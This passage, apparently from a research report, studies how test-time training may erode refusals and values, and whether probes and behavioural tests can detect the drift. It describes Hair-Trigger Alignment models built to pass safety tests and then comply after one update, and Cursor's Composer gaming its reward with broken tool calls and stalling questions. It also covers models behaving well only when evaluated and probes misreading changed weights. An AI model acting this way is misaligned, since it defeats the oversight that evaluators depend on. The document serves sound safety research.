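Random weight changes would rarely damage an old skill, for the reason given in the geometric account of lost refusals. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied real updates in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*. They trained networks on one task, started training them on another, and compared the update with the directions in which the old task's loss rises fastest. Nearly 10 per cent of the update's squared length lay in the 0.06 per cent of directions to which that loss was most sensitive. Such overlap appeared even when the old task was classifying images and the new one was judging the sentiment of text.

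For a small update Δθ to a well-trained model, they approximate the rise in the old task's loss as

½ × A × ‖Δθ‖² × c,

where c is the average sensitivity to random changes and A measures how strongly the update favours sensitive directions. A random update has an A of about 1. In the experiments, the overlap made forgetting roughly a thousand times worse. With an A of 1,000, an update can be 32 times shorter than a random one and do the same damage, so a small change in the weights is not reassuring by itself.

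The explanation lies in how layers multiply one another. Suppose a network computes

output = b₁a₁x₁ + b₂a₂x₂,

and the old task has left a₁ and b₁ at 1 but a₂ and b₂ at 0.01. A new task now produces an output error e, with both inputs equal to 1. The gradient is e × b₁ = e for a₁ and only 0.01e for a₂. The old task's output is also a hundred times as sensitive to a₁ as to a₂, again because b₁ is a hundred times b₂. The new task therefore changes most the weight on which the old task most depends. In a single-layer network, with output a₁x₁ + a₂x₂, no later weight multiplies the gradient, and the effect disappears.

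The proof covers only networks without nonlinear steps, and only the first step of new training. The experiments used mainly image models and measured skills, not values. Still, Peng and colleagues found that the first step overlaps substantially with the sensitive directions. This challenges the geometric account of lost refusals, which assumes that the first gradient almost avoids those directions and later steps curve into them. If the same overlap holds for refusals in language models, even one update could weaken them.

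This mechanism is more relevant to TTT-E2E than to Gated DeltaNet, because TTT-E2E sends the gradient of the whole model's prediction error back through several pretrained MLPs, while Gated DeltaNet updates a single matrix to correct that matrix's own recall error. One known remedy is to restrict updates to directions that matter little to old tasks. Peng and colleagues extended this restriction to the gradients that flow back through the network, which cut the average accuracy loss on earlier image tasks from about 10 percentage points to about 1. The update rules of TTT-E2E and In-Place TTT do not include this kind of restriction.

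### Skills that are hidden but not erased

A model can also lose access to something it still stores. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, argue that this causes many drops in performance. Early training steps on a new task disrupt what they call task alignment, which refers to how the model applies its knowledge to a task, not to its values. Freezing the bottom layers substantially reduced the problem in four settings.

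Wang (2025), in *Real-Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning*, adds that 50 to 100 examples are often enough to restore the old performance. According to Wang, models maintain strong task alignment only over the first three to five tokens of an answer, so disrupting those tokens can make the rest of the answer worse. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the alignment score fell from 0.85 at the first token to 0.42 at the tenth. Wang counts a loss as spurious when internal activations have moved less than a chosen threshold, so the number of spurious cases depends partly on that threshold.

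In some conditions, forgetting partly reverses on its own. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on invented biographies and then fine-tuned it only on new people. The new people's answers, such as their cities, never appeared in one group of the old biographies. Recall of that group collapsed, partly recovered without further training on it, and then slowly eroded.

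An example with made-up scores shows the difference between collapse and erosion. For an old question, the model scores the correct answer, Paris, at 5, another old answer, Rome, at 3, and a new answer, Lima, at 2. Fine-tuning adds 4 to the new answers on every question, so Lima wins with 6. Paris still beats Rome, so subtracting the common shift of 4 restores the correct answer. If fine-tuning instead lowers Paris to 1 on this question alone, Rome beats Paris, and no common correction can restore the correct answer.

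Palit and colleagues attribute the recovery to normalisation, which keeps activations at a fixed overall size. A large common shift therefore shrinks the parts that distinguish one fact from another. This helps at first, while the model still has the new facts wrong. Once the model has learned them individually, the shift also shrinks the parts that distinguish the new facts, so further training removes it.

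They tested the idea on OLMo 2 1B, a public language model. When the new facts were about invented people with random employers and cities, recall of old facts collapsed and then recovered. When the new facts were about real products and their manufacturers, recall of old facts did not recover during training. In both cases, removing the strongest single direction from each weight update restored most of the lost facts, but it also reduced recall of the new ones. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

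Refusals may behave in a similar way, since a little renewed safety training quickly restored them in experiments by Guo and colleagues, though this inference extends findings about facts to values. Hidden refusals also give no protection until they are restored. In the biography experiments, the model recovered only after it had learned the new facts, but TTT-E2E usually reads a passage only once. It might therefore stay in the collapsed state for a whole document, until its weights are reset.

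### Rehearsal priming

Training can leave traces that affect how fast a behaviour returns. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, call this rehearsal priming. They fine-tuned models on safe answers to harmful requests, then on unsafe answers, then on safe answers again. The third stage always started from a checkpoint whose safety score was close to the original baseline. Models trained longer in the first stage became safe faster in the third.

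The effect also worked in the opposite direction. Huang and colleagues trained models on data that made them broadly misaligned, corrected them with harmless data, and then exposed them to the bad data again. The misaligned behaviour returned within a few steps, and it returned faster when the initial exposure had been longer. Positive and negative sentiment in film reviews followed the same pattern. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, and also Qwen3-8B in all but the safety tests, with three runs per condition.

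In their theory, the pull of new training data depends on

(p⁺ − p⁻) · q,

where p⁺ is the model's distribution over next tokens when its answer will be aligned, p⁻ is the distribution when it won't be, and q is the distribution in the training data. Suppose the training answers all start with "Sorry". Two models refuse half of all harmful requests, and neither ever starts a harmful answer with that word. One starts 90 per cent of its refusals with "Sorry", and the other 30 per cent. Their refusal rates are equal, but the pull at the first token is 0.9 for one and 0.3 for the other. The theory also predicts an opposing pull back towards earlier behaviour, which is stronger when a model's answers are more uniform. Models trained on less varied safe answers did lose their safety faster.

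Huang and colleagues did not measure these forces directly, and they studied only supervised fine-tuning on limited data. The evidence for priming is stronger than the evidence for this explanation of it.

Priming works only if some trace of the earlier training survives in the weights. A full reset removes that trace from the fast weights, so drift from one document can't speed up the same drift in the next. If the weights carry over, later text might suppress an unwanted tendency without removing it, and a short passage could then bring it back. Trained values benefit from the same effect, because the slow weights still hold the results of the original training.

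### How quickly a forget gate removes drift

If a gate removes a constant share α of the memory at each token, the share of a stored item that remains after t tokens is (1 − α)^t. The half-life is the number of tokens after which half is left:

ln(0.5) / ln(1 − α).

With a gate of 0.1 per cent, half of the stored content remains after about 693 tokens (−0.6931 / −0.0010005), a quarter after 1,386, and less than 0.01 per cent after 10,000. The same figures apply to trained content in the memory's starting weights. All of these figures are for a memory that is a single matrix. In a simple two-layer memory, halving every weight can cut the output to a quarter, so recall may fade faster.

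Decay also limits how far steady pressure can push the memory. If each token adds 0.01 in the same direction, the total reaches 100 after 10,000 tokens without a gate. With a gate that removes 0.1 per cent of the memory at each token, the total levels off at 0.01 / 0.001 = 10, where the amount removed equals the amount added. The drift lasts as long as the pressure does, and the most recent text has the most influence. After 10,000 tokens, an instruction from early in the document would have almost completely faded from the memory.

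Items stored in Titans have no fixed half-life, because the gate that erases them depends on the text the model reads next. Suppose the gate removes 0.1 per cent of what is stored per token in ordinary prose, 0.001 per cent per token during a long legal argument, and half at a change of topic. A stored item would have a half-life of 693 tokens in the prose and about 69,300 in the argument. Designers have a practical reason to accept this variation, because *Forgetting Transformer* (2025) reports that, in experiments with attention layers, models whose gates depended on the text always predicted text better than models whose gates didn't.

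Some designs give each part of the memory its own gate, so some content can last much longer than the rest. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (Lindqvist and Orvieto, 2026) reports half-lives for several designs trained to copy sequences, calculated from the average logarithm of the share retained at each token. In Kimi Delta Attention, a relative of Gated DeltaNet, 44 per cent of the memory's channels had a half-life below one token. Almost all the others kept at least 95.8 per cent over 4,096 updates, which implies a half-life of at least 66,000 tokens. In Gated DeltaNet, which has one gate per head (a separate section of the memory), half-lives exceeded a billion tokens.

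A model can have a forget gate that hardly forgets. Switching off decay in the trained Gated DeltaNet model left its copying accuracy at 88.0 per cent. The model still copied recent items better than early ones (90.6 against 85.3 per cent). Lindqvist and Orvieto link this pattern to its update rule, not to decay. Each result comes from a single training run, and copying rewards a model for keeping everything, so gates trained on ordinary language could behave differently. A developer would have to measure how long drift lasts in a particular model, because they could infer little from the presence of a gate.

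### An independent test of the Titans memory

The amount of drift there is to forget also depends on how strongly the memory affects the model's answers. Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) reimplemented Titans for *Titans Revisited* because Google had released no code and the original paper left several design choices unclear. They mainly tested the variant that gives the memory's output to attention as extra context.

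The memory helped when it was trained with the rest of the model. On film recommendations, it raised the mean reciprocal rank, which measures how near the top of the list the right film appears, from 0.34 to 0.43. An established recommendation model scored 0.45. When the task was to predict hidden words in news articles, removing the memory lowered accuracy from 5.5 to 5.2 per cent.

Di Nepi and colleagues trained the model on 30 per cent of a news collection, froze everything except the memory, and kept updating the memory through its recall loss. After 50 passes over the data, accuracy had changed by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and further training slowly lowered it. They suggest that the frozen layers kept producing keys and values that no longer suited the changing memory.

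This is weak evidence that a Titans memory beside frozen layers would cause little drift. The model predicted few of the hidden words correctly at the start, so it had little skill to lose. Individual answers can also change while average accuracy stays stable, and nobody measured refusals or stances. The slow decline after many passes matters mainly for a memory that never resets.

### Resetting, carrying over and merging

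The table below compares four ways of handling the changes each session leaves behind. It shows the total drift at the end of a session, before any reset or merging, assuming that every session adds one unit of drift in the same direction.

| Arrangement | Session 1 | Session 10 | Session 100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reset after every session | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Carry everything over | 1 | 10 | 100 |
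| Carry over, with half decaying between sessions | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Merge a tenth into the slow weights, then reset | 1 | 1.9 | 10.9 |

After ten sessions, merging produces about as much drift as decay. After a hundred, it has produced more than five times as much, and resetting the fast weights would leave 9.9 of the 10.9 units in place. Real sessions would push in different directions and partly cancel, as the seven language tasks did in Wu's table. The example shows only what happens when some of the pressure is consistent, as it might be for an assistant that always works for the same company.

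*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to merge memories in a model whose blocks update at different speeds. The model "sleeps" at set intervals. Before a faster block changes, the system adds a small set of new parameters to the next slower block and trains them so that the model will still give the same answers after the change. It then updates the faster block and clears the temporary parameters that earlier sleeps had added to it.

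The system freezes all the older parameters while it trains the new ones, which protects old knowledge from overwriting. But it trains the new parameters to match the model as it stands just before sleep. If that model has become more willing to mislead customers, the new parameters learn to reproduce this too, and clearing the faster block no longer removes it. This is an inference, because *Language Models Need Sleep* does not test values. Its method beat learning from context alone on text classification and questions about long documents.

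*Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (2026) uses "sleep" for a process other than merging. The model makes several extra passes to refine its fast weights before the corresponding text leaves the attention cache. Resetting the fast weights could still undo what this process stores.

Keeping new information in text can also reduce the need to change slow weights. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) combines reinforcement learning with text that carries part of what the model needs for a task. The combined method needed 1.4 to 3 times fewer training samples than reinforcement learning alone to reach the same reward, and its slow weights ended closer to the original model's. The distance between two models' weights doesn't show whether their values differ.

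### Bounded and unbounded updates

The post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls updates unbounded if an agent can drift arbitrarily far from the version developers evaluated before deployment. It treats boundedness as a matter of degree and argues that the risks are much worse when updates are both unbounded and hard to interpret.

By this standard, a model that resets after every document has fairly tight bounds, because each document starts from the evaluated version, though a very long document still allows many updates. A model that carries everything over has no obvious bound. Decay limits the size of a memory's contents as long as individual writes stay limited, but limiting the weights does not bound the model's behaviour. In Saka's experiment with 30 facts, a very small weight change did serious damage.

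The post describes three routes to value change, and all of them depend on updates that last:

- **Training on the job.** Learning during deployment acts like a new phase of post-training, except that nobody has selected the data with alignment in mind. The post compares this to people who become less honest about their time when they bill by the hour.
- **Reflection.** An agent that thinks about conflicts between its goals may replace several of them with a simpler, broader one. An agent with lasting memory can keep that conclusion after the session and build on it.
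- **Spread between copies.** If many copies of a model share a memory or weight updates, a value that one copy acquires can reach the rest.

A reset after each session would block all three routes within the fast weights, but it would also erase anything useful the model learned there during the session. Separate memories for each user, as in Delta N-gram, would limit the spread between copies but not the drift within one user's memory. These routes are plausible, but the post supports them with arguments and analogies rather than measurements.

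### Repeated character training

For agents whose weights change during deployment, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that developers might require continued character training, which trains a model to act according to a chosen set of values and traits. The agent could get a small amount of this training every day before redeployment.

A release cycle fast enough for this already exists. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor, which makes a tool for programmers, retrains its Composer model on users' reactions. Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours, after testing for significant regressions. Each version's weights stay fixed until the next version replaces it, so Composer is not a TTT model.

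Composer's history also shows how training during deployment can change behaviour unexpectedly. Cursor had discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the penalty. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward didn't penalise it for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues corrected both problems by changing the training system. They noticed the second through monitoring, because the model was making fewer and fewer edits, but a gradual change in honesty might not leave such an obvious sign.

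Whether daily character training would keep drift bounded depends on how much it corrects. If each day's work adds one unit of drift and the training removes a fifth of the accumulated total, drift levels off at 5 units before each correction and 4 after it. If the training instead removes a fixed half unit each day, drift grows by half a unit a day without limit.

Rehearsal priming gives some support to the proposal, because a model that has already had character training should need less of it to recover. But priming also works for bad behaviour. Daily training could restore good answers while leaving traces of the drift in the weights, and the next day's work might then revive the drift more quickly. Resetting the model to an earlier set of weights before each day's character training would avoid this, but would also discard what the agent had learned since then.

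## Can tools made for fixed transformers detect drift in these systems?

A developer who retrains an agent's character every day needs to know how far the agent has drifted since the day before. Researchers designed most drift measures for transformers with fixed weights. Some are based on a model's activations, and others on scores of its answers. A finding about drift applies to a TTT model only if researchers can measure the same quantity in that model.

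### Internal measures in models without full attention

Mamba and RWKV are recurrent language models, which carry a fixed-size state from one token to the next. Their weights stay fixed during use. The state serves a similar purpose to the matrix in Gated DeltaNet, and *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) reports that RWKV-7, a later version of RWKV, uses the same kind of delta-rule update as Gated DeltaNet.

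Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tried three transformer tools on RNNs, including steering and the tuned lens. Steering adds a vector to the activations to make a behaviour more or less likely. It changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model, compared with 0.2 in a similar transformer. In both models, it had little or no effect on several behaviours, including refusal. The tuned lens, which converts intermediate activations into predictions of the next token, worked much as it does in transformers.

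The third tool was a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property of the input from the activations. Paulo and colleagues trained models to answer falsely whenever the name "Bob" appeared. Probes fitted to text without "Bob" could still identify the correct answer when the model gave a false one. The researchers also steered both kinds of recurrent model by changing the state directly, so a drift measure for such models could use the state as well as the activations.

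Tools that examine individual attention heads have no direct counterpart in Mamba. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) first had to reconstruct an attention-like matrix from Mamba's internal calculations. They then identified the components that respond most to new input. Disabling these components raised a 130-million-parameter model's perplexity on all nine kinds of fact they tested, by 46 to 475 per cent. But they had selected 668 of the 768 components, so the result reveals little about where the model keeps any particular fact.

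In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) studied refusal in transformers, two Mamba models, RWKV-6 and Zamba2, a hybrid of Mamba and attention. They ran the same prompts through two models and looked for a rotation that lined up the two sets of activations. A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so it can't create a distinction that the second model lacks.

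A probe trained on Llama and then rotated separated harmful from harmless prompts in Falcon-Mamba almost perfectly, with an AUC (the probability that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one) of 1.00. On the hardest category of prompts, which the researchers kept out of training, the rotated probe scored 0.75 and Falcon-Mamba's own probe 0.78. When they fitted the rotation to mismatched prompts, the AUC fell to 0.33, worse than guessing. Changing the transferred direction also changed refusals in every architecture, although the evidence was weaker for RWKV-6 and for the attention layers in Zamba2.

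The architectures differed in where the researchers had to read the refusal direction. The direction was clearest in the output of a component, such as an attention layer in a transformer or a Mamba block, before the model added that output to the running total from earlier layers. Where the researchers applied the direction mattered much less. In a TTT model, the natural places to read it would be the output of the memory or of the updated MLP.

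None of these models takes gradient steps on its weights during use. The results suggest that researchers can find refusal in a new architecture, but they don't show that a measurement made before an update remains valid after it.

### Why a probe may misread changed weights

A linear probe computes a score

s = w · x + b,

where x is the activation and w and b are fixed numbers from the probe's own training. If an update moves the activation by d, the score changes by w · d. As with the output layer's choice between two tokens, only the part of d that lies along w counts. The probe treats that movement as a change in the property it measures, whatever the cause.

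Suppose harmless prompts produce the activation (0, 0), harmful ones produce (2, 0), and the probe flags a prompt when the first number exceeds 1. An update that adds (1.5, 0) to every activation makes the probe flag harmless prompts too. The model still separates the two groups as well as before, and the AUC is still perfect because harmful prompts still score higher. An update that rotates the harmful activation by 90 degrees, to (0, 2), makes the probe miss every harmful prompt. A 30-degree rotation gives about (1.73, 1), which the probe still flags.

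Measured rotations have been closer to the harmless case. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to later models built from them. One group of these later models was trained on 800,000 examples selected with the help of a stronger reasoning model. The direction separating unsafe from safe prompts turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC changed by no more than 0.027 on the main test and 0.053 on a second one. The size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUC.

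These successors had undergone far more training than a TTT model receives from one document, which is some reason to expect probes to survive test-time updates. But AUC measures only ranking, so a monitor with a fixed threshold could still raise false alarms if all the scores shifted together, as in the example. The probes were also imperfect to begin with, flagging 29 to 42 per cent of benign prompts that sounded harmful.

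A probe that reads only layers before the updated blocks would miss the effect of the updates. TTT-E2E updates only the last quarter of its blocks, so in a 32-layer model, activations in the first 24 layers stay exactly the same on a fixed prompt with the earlier text removed. Tsatsos's probes on Llama-3.1-8B all read layers between 12 and 23, and Kaplan took internal readings from the same family at layer 14. In a model of that depth with TTT-E2E's updates, both measurements would show no drift, however much the answers changed.

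A failed probe doesn't prove that the model's values have drifted. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (Aleksandrov, Bashirov et al., 2026) kept the weights of a 2-billion-parameter model fixed and changed only its context. Adding meaningless padding altered the activations and made a probe less accurate. A test-time training experiment therefore needs a similar control, in which the model updates on neutral text of the same length.

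Aleksandrov and colleagues copied the difference between two conditions into the model's activations to find out which changes affected the output. At a late layer, copying the exact difference for each prompt closed 83 to 92 per cent of the gap in output probabilities. Copying the average difference across prompts did no better than using a random direction in the settings they tested. An average drift score could also miss the part of a change that affects a particular answer.

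One remedy is to refit the probe after each update. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) does this while training models to lower a probe's score. With a frozen probe, the score can fall while the unwanted behaviour continues. Test-time updates don't normally train the model to lower a probe's score, but they can still change its activations. Refitting with Tsatsos's 450 prompts after each of 32 updates would require 14,400 prompt evaluations for a single document.

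Unlabelled text might reduce the work of refitting probes. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) tests whether neutral text is enough to transfer a probe between models, and finds that simple probes based on average differences transfer best. Even a successful refit shows only that the model still represents harm, and the work on lost refusals found that a model can keep that representation but stop acting on it.

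The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes "differential interpretability", which would track whether the mechanisms behind a safe behaviour survive learning. Checks could then run on every batch of updates and might detect damage before the model's answers change. The Initiative acknowledges that mature methods for this don't yet exist.

### A calibrated behavioural test

Behavioural measures avoid the problem of moving activations, but a model's answers vary even when its weights don't. Kaplan designed *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* to separate real changes from this noise. It has three sets of questions:

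- The self-interest set asks whether the model turns down resources, access or influence that its task doesn't require. It has 30 questions, each in six wordings.
- The oversight set asks whether the model accepts being stopped or modified, also with 30 questions in six wordings.
- The harmful-request set has 35 requests that the model should refuse.

A separate language model classifies each answer. Drift is the difference in the percentage of aligned answers between the altered model and a reference model. For the main comparisons, Kaplan used a reference that had trained on the same medical questions with correct answers. This matters because training on correct medical advice alone seemed to weaken refusals. In exploratory comparisons, refusals fell by 19 percentage points in Llama and by 31 in Qwen with reasoning off.

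To calibrate the test, Kaplan asked each of 40 model configurations every question twice. Nothing had changed between the two rounds, so any apparent drift was a false alarm. At a 95 per cent confidence level, chance should produce about two false alarms in 40. The test produced two for self-interest, one for oversight and none for harmful requests.

The instrument can also miss real drift. Kaplan reports the smallest change the instrument would detect 80 per cent of the time. For self-interest, this was about 3 points in Qwen with reasoning on, and about 6.5 to 11 points in Qwen with reasoning off and in Llama. For harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. The smallest detectable change shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it requires four times as many questions. A better classifier would help less, because most of the noise came from the models' randomness.

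A single overall score can hide drift. In a preliminary test across seven dimensions, the overall score moved by a statistically insignificant 2.6 points, while the self-interest score fell by about 18. The reasoning setting also matters. After Qwen was trained on data that was three-quarters harmful, its reasoning hid a drift of about 30 points on self-interest.

### What the test needs when the model keeps changing

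The calibration assumes that every question goes to the same model, but a TTT model may update while it answers. If the 180 self-interest prompts and their answers ran in one session and each pair averaged 500 tokens, they would fill about 90 of TTT-E2E's batches, and the model's fast weights would differ between the first question and the last. Asking each question in six wordings would add repetition, which can strengthen an association in designs such as In-Place TTT.

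An evaluator could save the fast weights at the point of interest and restore that copy before every question. The evaluator would also have to choose whether to let the model update while it answers. Pausing updates would measure the saved state, while allowing them would show how the model behaves in use. The choice could matter for long answers, which may fill several TTT-E2E batches.

The calibration would also need to cover the text that caused the drift. Asking more questions after the model has processed one political archive gives a more precise estimate of that archive's effect, but it can't show the effect of political archives in general. For that, the evaluator would need several archives, each treated as an independent observation. Kaplan counts each question once for the same reason, even when it appears in six wordings.

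Frequent testing raises the number of false alarms. With a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and 32 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95³² ≈ 81 per cent.

A monitor that tests successive states of a model would need a stricter threshold or confirmation from a second test to limit false alarms, even though the tests wouldn't be fully independent. If the deployed agent keeps what it learns from a test, the evaluation becomes part of its training. It might learn to recognise evaluations and behave well only during them, so the evaluator should test a copy and then discard it.

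### Identical behaviour before an update

Even a perfect test of a model's present behaviour can't guarantee how it will behave after its next update. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves this by constructing two networks that give the same output for every input but behave differently after one gradient step.

The simplest example is a model with two weights, a and b, that computes the output abx from an input x. Suppose the model refuses when the output is positive and complies when it is negative. Both models in the table train on one data point, with input 1 and target 0.8, using a step size of 0.1.

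| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Weights before the step | a = 1, b = 1 | a = 10, b = 0.1 |
| Output for input 1 before | 1 | 1 |
| Weights after the step | a = 0.98, b = 0.98 | a = 9.998, b = −0.1 |
| Output for input 1 after | 0.96 | −1.00 |

The output error before the step is 0.2 in both models. The gradient for b is this error times a, so b changes ten times as much in Model B. The large value of a then magnifies the change, and Model B switches from refusing to complying. Nobody could have told the two models apart by questioning them before the update.

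In the full proof, a network ends in two matrices, W₂W₁. For any invertible matrix A,

(W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁) = W₂W₁,

so inserting A leaves every output unchanged but alters the gradients. Bakman and colleagues show that someone can choose A so that one step on a given set of examples produces a chosen forbidden output. With h hidden units, the same method can store up to h − 1 such outputs.

The proof assumes that the evaluator sees only inputs and outputs. It also assumes that the update changes only the last two matrices and minimises a squared error, though the researchers say the argument extends to other losses. The network's builder chooses A for a particular step size and set of training examples. The update must start from a nonzero error, and its direction must be related to the input that the builder wants to affect. The proof shows that fragile networks exist, but not how often ordinary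 training produces them.

To test the idea on language models, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B to behave well at their current weights and badly after one step on 32 harmless examples. On one set of harmful requests, the fragile Llama answered safely 95.4 per cent of the time before the step and 8.5 per cent after it. The ordinary Llama scored 97.5 per cent before and 97.3 per cent after. The drop depended partly on the examples used in the step. After a step on school mathematics, the fragile Llama still answered safely 92.3 per cent of the time. With a step size ten times smaller, the researchers couldn't produce a model that passed before the update and failed after it.

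Bakman and colleagues don't claim that such models arise naturally, but the way TTT models are trained is a reason for extra care. According to *Universal Test-Time Training*, outer-loop training learns the starting fast weights in the same way as MAML, a method for preparing a network to learn quickly from a few updates. The deliberately fragile models were made with a similar procedure. A TTT model's outer loop normally rewards good prediction after an update, which doesn't inherently favour fragility, but it does shape behaviour that may appear only after the model has read something.

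Similarly, in the gated MLPs that In-Place TTT uses, multiplying one of the frozen matrices by 10 and dividing W_down by 10 leaves the initial output unchanged. The intermediate activations are then ten times as large, so the next update to W_down is also ten times as large. Later tokens' activations are ten times as large too, so the update's effect on the output is 100 times as large. Two models that give identical answers before an update could therefore differ by a factor of 100 in how strongly the same text affects them. This is an inference from the update rule.

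In a summary of the work, Bakman and colleagues conclude that certification must examine the weights, the update rule or the behaviour after an update. With TTT, an evaluator can test the behaviour after an update by giving the model a document and then questioning it, but this covers only the documents the evaluator tries.

### Testing and forecasting trajectories

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose a broader response to the limits of testing a system once. They suggest mapping the behaviours a system can reach as it learns and forecasting how a particular copy will change.

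To build the map, evaluators would run many copies of the system through long series of interactions in a controlled environment. The inputs could come from a fixed script, from simulated users who react to the system's answers, or from the system's own choices. At regular intervals, the evaluators would pause learning and test each copy's capabilities and propensities. A fixed script makes copies easy to compare, but simulated users can reveal feedback loops, such as when a user becomes more insistent after the model gives way once.

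The test results would also serve as training data for a forecasting model. At each point on a path, the model would predict the results of later tests from the system's current state and upcoming inputs. It would also report its uncertainty, so operators could intervene when a copy became hard to predict. Pacchiardi and colleagues point to a Bayesian model that already predicts how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence accumulates in its context. Predicting the effects of changing weights may be considerably harder.

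Models that update their weights at test time present two basic obstacles, one of which is sensitivity to small differences. If a tiny difference between two copies of a model doubled every ten updates, it would be 1,024 times as large after 100 updates. A forecast based on one copy would then be of little use for predicting the other, even if the evaluator knew the update rule exactly. Random variation in the model's answers wouldn't necessarily prevent this.

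The other obstacle is that a system may have several stable outcomes, which Pacchiardi and colleagues call attractors. An assistant might usually settle into careful behaviour but, after a rare series of conversations, settle into routinely giving way to users. A single test run that ended this way would prove that the second outcome exists. If every run ended in careful behaviour, evaluators would have no evidence of the second outcome, and they could not rule it out with any number of runs without further assumptions about the system. An attacker could search for the rare series.

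Their suggested remedies include update rules that bring different states closer together, limits on how much experience a system accumulates, and automatic pauses when forecasts become unreliable. A forget gate partly provides the first. If two single-matrix memories receive identical writes and have the same gate, the difference between them fades at the same rate as a stored item. But in a full model, the two memories would produce different activations, which could lead to different writes. A reset limits accumulated experience more directly, so a forecast has to cover only one document.

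### A three-way comparison

A controlled experiment could show whether text affects a model's values differently depending on where the model stores it. Every condition should start from the same pretrained model and use the same stream of text. In-Place TTT suits this experiment because it keeps full attention, so one model can either hold the text in context or write it to fast weights. The comparison is harder with TTT-E2E because its attention window is short.

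The researchers would compare three main conditions:

- **Context:** the text stays in the attention window and updates are off.
- **Fast weights:** the model updates as it processes the text, and the researchers remove the text from the window before asking questions.
- **Fine-tuning:** ordinary training changes the slow weights on the same text, which is also absent during questioning.

Each condition would need at least three streams, one arguing for a value, one arguing against it and a neutral one of the same length. A fourth condition with both attention and updates on would show how the two effects combine in normal use. The test could combine Kaplan's questions with new ones about the value the streams discuss.

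The researchers would test the model before it reads anything, at several points while it reads, and after a reset. Every test during reading should use a saved copy of the model. Each set of 100 questions, asked in six wordings across three main conditions, three streams and five test points, would require 27,000 answers.

The table shows how to interpret the main patterns during reading.

| Result | What it would suggest |
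|---|---|
| Context and fast weights shift answers by similar amounts towards the text's position, while fine-tuning has a different effect | For the values tested, the update works more like context |
| Fast weights and fine-tuning both weaken refusals after neutral text, while context does not | The updating process itself damages trained behaviour |
| The opposing texts move answers in opposite directions in all three conditions | The content causes drift wherever the model stores it |
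| Context shifts answers but fast weights do not, although the fast weights improve prediction of the text | The update learns from the text without carrying over its values |
| Fast weights change neither the answers nor prediction of the text | The update was too weak for a useful comparison |

A reset would clear the window in the context condition and restore the starting values in the fast-weight condition. Both should return the model to its original behaviour, within the measured noise. If drift remained, the likely causes would be an incomplete reset, a stored note or a leftover cache. In the fine-tuning condition, drift should remain after a new session starts, because the trained weights would still be in place. Restoring the original checkpoint would further check the procedure.

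Kaplan made a limited comparison of two of these locations, the weights and the prompt. Training on 6,000 harmful medical answers lowered Qwen's aligned self-interest answers by 12 points with reasoning on. Putting 100 harmful exchanges in the prompt produced no detectable change, with any effect bounded at 2.5 points in either direction. But training used 60 times as many examples, and Kaplan didn't test the prompt condition with reasoning off. The harmful prompts also left 55 of 790 test questions unanswered, which could affect the comparison.

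Update size is a serious confound in the full experiment. Equal learning rates wouldn't make fast-weight updates and fine-tuning equally strong, because they change different parameters. The researchers could vary the strength of each and compare the two at settings where they equally improve prediction of unseen passages from the same source. They should also report how much each method changes output probabilities on unrelated prompts.

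The experiment also needs a model with safety training, because a base model may have few stable refusals to lose. Safety training with test-time updates off may leave the model poorly prepared for switching them on, while training with updates on may teach it to preserve its refusals. Testing both versions would separate the effect of the architecture from the effect of how the model was trained.

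Scale could also change the result, since larger models sometimes lose less safety during fine-tuning and may use long contexts better. The comparison should therefore include at least two model sizes trained with the same recipe. Comparing a small TTT model with a large commercial transformer would not separate the effects of scale, post-training and update method.
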